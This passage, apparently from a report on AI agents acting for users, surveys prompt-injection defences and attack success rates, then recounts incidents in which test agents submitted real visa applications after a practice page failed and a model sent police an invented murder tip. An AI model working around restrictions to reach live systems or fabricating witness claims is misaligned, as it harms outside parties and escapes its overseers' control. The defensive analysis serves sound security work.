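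Researchers still use AgentDojo, but a model can do well on it by treating all outside text as suspect. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer test, AgentDyn, which puts more emphasis on helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored the clinic's notice about phoning would lose points on such a test.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to keep following the higher-ranked instruction. When this works, the agent remains almost as useful, because it finishes the task instead of stopping.

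Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports some of the best recent results. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions, and ran them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Fable 5.1 did worst in computer use, at 4.1%.

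These figures don't isolate the effect of source ranking. The Claude models were tested without defences specific to prompt injection, but with Anthropic's standard classifiers for dangerous requests, which pass some requests to an older model. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so a model might resist all of them and still be open to a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the agentic safety of the earlier Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to that of two previous models, and that it had the best score yet on a Gray Swan test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It finds comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both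 descriptions of Mythos 5 could be accurate, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier is trained to flag suspicious content. It can be a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's internal signals. It can inspect a tool result before the model acts on it, or a tool call before the harness runs it. Anthropic's automatic mode does both, so an attack has to get past two different checks.

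In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, a detector cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Newer classifiers may well be better, but even a correct detection can stop a task unnecessarily. *BASIS* (2026) distinguishes between content that contains an injection and content whose injection would work. If Joan's agent would have ignored the passage on the clinic's page, a classifier that halts the errand leaves her without an appointment and protects nobody. Anyone who could write on that page could then block every patient's agent by triggering the classifier. *BASIS* measures these unnecessary refusals separately and reduces them by also predicting whether the injection would succeed.

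### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can observe what fails and try something else. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes two studies from 2025 that tested published defences against attacks that adapted in this way. Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they examined, and Nasr and colleagues reported similar failures among twelve more. Many of these defences had looked strong in their original evaluations.

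Some of Anthropic's tests now use attackers trained or refined against Claude models. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker has practised on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. The browser test reuses attacks developed against an earlier Claude model and allows ten attempts at each scenario. These are the results for Fable 5.1. The added defences are classifiers that check incoming content. The browser test also adds a classifier that checks tool calls.

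| Test | Successful attempts | With added defences | Scenarios breached | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the classifiers stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this set-up highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try.

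All the successful attacks in that test were against Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a classifier suspects dangerous cybersecurity work. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks in those succeeded. The classifier may have diverted the more dangerous attacks, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the older model. Still, this cybersecurity safeguard sent most of the requests to a model that was vulnerable to hostile instructions.

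*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) built an adaptive attacker from a language model and ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That is strong evidence for checks outside the model, but the task suited them because code can easily look for a known secret that should never appear. Joan's date of birth is harder to protect because the clinic needs it, so the check has to consider where the agent is sending it.

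### Giving the agent less power

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. For Joan's errand, the harness could restrict `send_email` to the clinic's known address and hide the rest of her inbox. An injection could still change what the agent writes to the clinic, but it couldn't make the agent email anyone else.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the model selects the tools it needs before it reads any outside content. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, while the rate in a related comparison without defences was as high as 47.7%. The method works well when the user wants something read and the attacker wants something sent. Joan's agent, for example, had no reason to select the phone on Monday morning. The method fails when the same tools serve both purposes, as they did in 17% of the cases, or when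 the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

Permissions are also hard to write for an agent that operates a screen. A rule can forbid `send_email` to unknown addresses, but when the agent clicks on a screen, the harness may detect only the position of the click. That click could open a menu or send Joan's medical history. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle. Least privilege is much easier to apply where a clinic offers proper tools through its website.

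### Separating the plan from the page

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents outside text from determining the agent's plan. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program. A second model reads outside content and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

Suppose Joan asks the agent to find the clinic's email address on its website and send the clinic her date of birth. The first model might write:

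```python
page = read_page("https://clinic.example/contact")
address = extract(page, "email address of the front desk")
birth_date = get_profile("date_of_birth")
send_email(to=address, body=birth_date)
```

The interpreter then carries it out:

1. It fetches the page and labels the content as coming from the clinic's website.
2. The second model extracts an email address. The address keeps the website's label, because it was derived from the page.
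3. The interpreter reads Joan's date of birth and labels it as private information from her profile.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the policy, which allows private information to go only to recipients in Joan's contacts or ones she has approved.
5. The recipient came from a web page, so the interpreter stops and asks Joan. If she had the clinic in her contacts and the program had taken the address from there, the email would have gone out without a question.

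The altered page can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the page. It could still make the second model return the wrong address, which the label is meant to catch. A rule based only on the tool would miss this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about systems that simply permit outgoing email, where an injection can still cause the system to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL also treats the language model as a black box, so developers can use it with models they can't retrain.

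Writing the plan before the agent has read anything makes the agent less flexible, because the plan can't respond to a notice that nobody expected. The first model could include a branch for clinics that require a phone call, but then the page's content determines which branch runs, and a hostile page could trigger the wrong one. Somebody also has to write the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the program uses a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

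The design also does not ensure that the page is accurate. If the clinic's site gives false opening hours, the program will use them. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case for isolated agents in general, in which a hotel listing leads the agent to recommend the hotel without taking any forbidden action.

It is uncertain how well such systems resist a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of CaMeL and Progent, an open-source system that also controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy and may try to falsify the labels or persuade the user to approve a harmful step. The paper describes the outcome as still unknown. If the attacker almost never succeeded, that would suggest that these defences are much stronger than the earlier ones.

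### Asking the user

CaMeL's fifth step depends on Joan noticing that the address is wrong. Approval can stop an attack that every other defence has missed, but it takes time, and people let many harmful actions through in the experiments by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues. An attacker can also write text meant to make the approval request look reasonable. Joan could judge the request much more easily if it showed that the address came from a web page and wasn't in her contacts.

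### Whether better training will be enough

The case for relying mainly on training rests on how quickly models have become more resistant to these attacks. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts could breach Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 14%. The tests may have differed, but the change is large. Supporters can also point out that employers give people email accounts even though people fall for fraudulent emails. On this view, an agent only needs to be reliable enough for the work it does, and strict limits would make it much less useful.

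Others think no amount of training can be enough. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still considered prompt injection an unresolved problem of the technology's architecture. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands, whereas fraudsters have to deceive people one by one. A low failure rate against this year's attackers is also weak evidence of how well a model will resist next year's.

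Developers can make sensible choices without settling this disagreement. The February and September results show that training can greatly reduce the risk, but the coding results show that a persistent attacker can still succeed. For an action that would do serious harm, a fixed limit is better wherever the harness can set one, and restricting Joan's emails to the clinic's address would barely inconvenience her. Phone calls are harder to limit because the harness can fix the number the agent dials, but whoever answers may ask for details that the clinic doesn't need. In a cascade, software can check the model's words for private information before the synthesiser speaks them. A speech-to-speech model leaves less opportunity for that check, so more depends on what the model learned in training.

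## Effects on people and offices outside the conversation

An agent can harm strangers even when no attacker has tampered with what it reads. In May and August 2026, a Claude model assigned to fill in a practice form sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. In July, a Claude model in another test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The report doesn't name the organisations involved, but a State Department official and the police gave their own accounts.

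### Twenty visa applications and a murder tip

An agent filling in visa applications submitted incomplete ones on the State Department's real website after its practice page failed to load or the model closed it, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model should have stopped before submitting them. According to a State Department official cited in *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), one application arrived in May and 19 in August, the department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.

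Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model given the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, typing in personal data and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a page about a murder that had a tip form. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. Models also invent phone numbers to fill empty boxes, but here the model presented made-up information as a witness's memory.

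*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the tip landed in spam and never reached the police unit that vets tips. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Better monitoring would have helped much more than quicker reporting, because the company took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it.

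Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations and will keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. That is fair given the known outcomes, which were partly due to the recipients' safeguards. A spam label kept the tip from investigators, but a tip that named a real person might have reached them. The police said their safeguards had limited the impact but had not made the fabrication less serious.

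The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump had created a few days earlier. Its leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and said this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't specify any penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force first met formally on 15 October and plans a system for companies to report incidents, but discussed no new laws or rules.

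### Practice sites that look real

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Users often want persistence. When the clinic's web form was no use at short notice, Joan Perry's agent phoned instead. Joan had approved the call, but nobody had approved a visit to the State Department.

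A model can't always tell which situation it is in. If a practice page and a live page produce the same context c, the probability of submitting the form is the same on both:

π(submit | c_practice) = π(submit | c_live)

Developers build practice sites to resemble real ones, so the model's context is often nearly the same on both. An agent that has learned to press a button on a practice site will also press it on the real one. The web address usually differs, but this helps only if the model detects the difference and gives it enough weight. In the Philadelphia case there was no practice site. The model had only an instruction, which left it to determine whether a false tip was "destructive".

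The limit therefore has to be in the agent's network access and permissions. For a test like the visa form, it could work like this:

1. The harness gives the browser access to the practice server and nothing else.
2. If the practice page fails to load, the run ends with an error.
3. If the model tries another address, the network refuses the connection and the harness alerts a person.

A list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden acts, because a forgotten entry makes a test fail instead of letting the agent send a real message, for example to the police. For tests that need a variety of real pages, the harness can supply saved copies. It could also let the agent load live pages but block form submissions, though this is less secure because some websites send information through what looks like an ordinary page request.

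Joan's agent needs the live internet, so the harness can't block access completely. It can let the agent read any page but submit forms only on the clinic's site, and only after Joan has approved the entries.

### More paperwork than an office can handle

An agent that submits an accurate form to the right office can still cause trouble if thousands of others do the same. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests sharply enough to substantially strain a public service. They count ordinary chatbots with web search as agents.

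Researchers collected 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests because so many are now written by AI. Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blame AI. Some letters to them ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have tried to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

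Nobody can read AI use directly off a count of applications, since new policies and economic trouble also increase demand. Schmitz and colleagues therefore included a case only if it met three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make the service cheaper or easier to use in some specific way.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- A government body or reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

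A language model helped search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, and people checked the results. Of the 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified. Government officials had made the attribution in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources had made it in the other 26.

Schmitz and colleagues say that their data can't establish how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argue that any explanation other than AI would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI, and an agency that wants a fee or a bigger budget has a reason to blame AI, which weakens the argument. Officials can recognise AI-written text in a 4,000-page letter, though, so AI is a more convincing explanation for longer submissions than for more numerous ones. Ninety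 per cent of the cases involved more complex requests, and 60% involved a greater number of requests.

In 87% of cases, the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. The evidence doesn't yet include agents that navigate government websites on their own, but they would be hard to detect because a short web form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

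To identify the services most at risk, the paper proposes a matrix of 13 factors. Some affect how likely a flood is, and others affect how much damage it would do. In shortened form:

| | Main factors | Risk is higher when |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Agents' abilities and price | Capable agents are cheap or free |
| | Design of the service | It accepts long text through an open website |
| | Effort and reward | Difficult paperwork used to put people off, and success is worth a lot |
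| Severity | Spare capacity | Staff process requests by hand, without standard data or digital identity checks |
| | Legal duties | The office must answer every request and can't easily change its budget or rules |
| | Cost of success | The budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply, or each success is expensive |

Courts and tax offices do badly on several of these criteria. A limit of one tax return per person each year helps tax offices, but a court may have no such limit on claims. The matrix ranks services but doesn't predict when a surge in submissions will come. Its designers built it from the same 84 cases, so those cases can't also be used to test it.

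### Fees and fair access

Many of the extra requests may come from people who were already entitled to what they are requesting. Government paperwork requires people to learn the rules, gather documents, write in an official style and answer repeated questions. Agents can help with all of this, and they help most the people who had the most trouble before, such as those who read slowly or are too ill to spend a day on a form. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because people reported potholes and other existing problems that would otherwise have gone unreported.

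Some governments tolerate difficult paperwork, or keep it on purpose, because it holds down demand. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If agents help every eligible person claim, the budget will be too small, even though the system is doing what the law intended.

The surge in German court cases could be a gain or a waste, depending on how often claimants win. Schmitz and colleagues find no sign that claimants' chances of success have risen. If the chances stayed the same, 55% more claims would mean 55% more people winning. If they fell sharply, most of the new claims would only make everyone else wait longer. To find out, a court would have to compare outcomes before and after the surge.

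The quickest way for a government to reduce demand is to charge a fee. Suppose people file a claim when its expected value is greater than its cost:

p × V > c + f

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the claim, c is the cost of the claimant's effort and f is the fee. The table uses invented figures to compare a doubtful claim for £200 with a strong claim for £50. Filing takes four hours by hand and half an hour with an agent, and an hour of the claimant's time is worth £15. In the last column, the government refunds the fee to anyone whose claim succeeds, so the expected fee is (1 − p) × f.

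| Claim | Expected value | Cost by hand | Cost with an agent | Agent and £35 fee | Agent and £50 refundable fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200, 20% chance | £40 | £60 | £7.50 | £42.50 | £47.50 |
| £50, 80% chance | £40 | £60 | £7.50 | £42.50 | £17.50 |

An agent makes both claims worth filing, though neither is worth filing by hand. The ordinary fee stops both again, because it deters a good small claim as much as a bad large one. The refundable fee stops only the doubtful claim, but it works only if people judge their chances sensibly, which they may not do if their agent is too encouraging. They also need £50 upfront, so a fair system would have to waive the fee for people who can't afford it.

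In-person appointments and limits on online access put off people who are poor, ill or unused to computers. In 17% of the cases, governments had already made access harder. In Japan, for example, the authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. In 25% of cases, governments had introduced AI tools of their own, mostly for one step of the work, and in 15% they had made small changes to the service.

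Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and expect such measures to be enough to keep offices running. They worry that a government caught by surprise will introduce a fee because a better service takes years to build. They recommend that governments assess their services now, check which responses are legal, and add digital identity to the most exposed services. Digital identity lets an office limit requests per person and reduce paperwork by filling in details it already holds. It would do little about 4,000-page letters, which need a limit on length.

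### Telling the receptionist that the caller is an AI

Phone calls interrupt people in a way that forms don't. When Google demonstrated Duplex in 2018, critics objected that the people who answered didn't seem to know they were talking to a machine. Google promised that the finished product would identify itself, as Gemini did in Woodward's minivan errand.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement is due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent general rule. California has restricted deceptive bots in sales and elections since 2019, but its law covers online communication, not phone calls.

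There are strong practical reasons for an agent to disclose that it is an AI. A receptionist who knows this can speak in complete sentences, avoid saying "ok" while the agent is talking, and ask it to repeat the date. Some people will hang up, leaving the user without an appointment, but they are entitled to decide whom they talk to. An agent that gets appointments by hiding what it is will also make people suspicious of the next caller.

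The harness can play the disclosure as a fixed phrase at the start of every phone call, so that it doesn't depend on the model's output. It should play the phrase again when a new person comes on the line, because they won't have heard it.

### The US rule on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which Congress wrote with recorded sales messages in mind, restricts phone calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A caller therefore generally needs the other person's consent before using one to phone a mobile or home line, except in emergencies and some exempted cases. People who receive an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

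The consent rule doesn't generally apply to a business's ordinary landline, so a call to the clinic's front desk would usually be allowed. The case of a hairdresser who takes bookings on her mobile is less clear. Publishing the number for customers may count as consent, but she might reasonably object that she never agreed to calls from machines. Private individuals have the clearest protection, and Grok Bot's rule of phoning them only with their consent fits the law.

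FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed requiring that disclosure in August 2024 but hadn't adopted the proposal by the end of 2025.

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices is now less secure. In June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act in private lawsuits. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices, though that seems unlikely because "artificial" describes a synthesised voice well. Judges have more room to disagree about what counts as consent.

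It is also uncertain who counts as the caller. A 2015 FCC order on messaging apps treated the user as the sender when the user chose whether, when and to whom to send a message. By that reasoning, Joan might be the caller if she tells her agent to phone a particular number. If she only asks for a haircut on Friday and the agent chooses five salons to call, the company that runs the agent looks more like the caller.

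### Fraudulent callers and wasted phone calls

Consent rules restrain companies that want to obey the law, but criminals can use the same voice technology. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. That fraud needed only a recording, but a voice agent can also answer questions, which makes it more useful to someone trying to get information out of a clinic.

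Disclosing that a caller is an AI doesn't solve this problem. A caller that says "I'm an AI assistant phoning for Joan Perry" may be lying about acting for Joan even if it is an AI. Knowing her date of birth proves little, because a thief may have it too. The clinic could text Joan at the number already in her record and ask her to confirm the change herself. Having Joan read a security code to her agent would be worse, because it would teach patients to give such codes to callers.

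Honest agents can also waste a lot of people's time. Suppose each customer's agent phones five garages to compare prices and books with one, and each call takes three minutes. The garages spend 15 minutes answering calls for every booking, including 12 minutes at garages that don't get the booking. People can already phone around like this, but few bother because they dislike waiting on hold. When an agent makes the calls, the customer doesn't have to wait on hold, so the wait no longer limits the number of calls.

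Businesses can turn off Google's automated phone calls, but they may lose customers to competitors that still accept them. Businesses could also publish their prices and free times in a form that agents can read, which would make most of these calls unnecessary. A small garage is less likely than a large chain to have the time or money to do this, so most of the calls may go to the businesses least able to handle them.

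### Who answers for a mistaken promise or order

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal reasoned in February 2024 that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

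Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but other judges may find the reasoning persuasive.

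The case concerned a company's software and its own customer, but an agent can also act for the customer. If Joan's agent orders two haircuts by mistake, the salon has done nothing wrong and can reasonably expect her to pay or cancel. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. Joan may have a complaint against the company that supplied her agent, but its terms of service will probably limit what she can recover. If the agent told the salon it was authorised to book only one haircut, she has a better argument for refusing the second.

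Neither rule helps someone who has no contract with the agent's user or its supplier. A patient who loses a slot to Joan's duplicate booking, for example, would have to show that Joan or the supplier had been careless and owed the patient a duty of care. Few people would sue over a dental appointment, so small harms of this kind will mostly go uncompensated.
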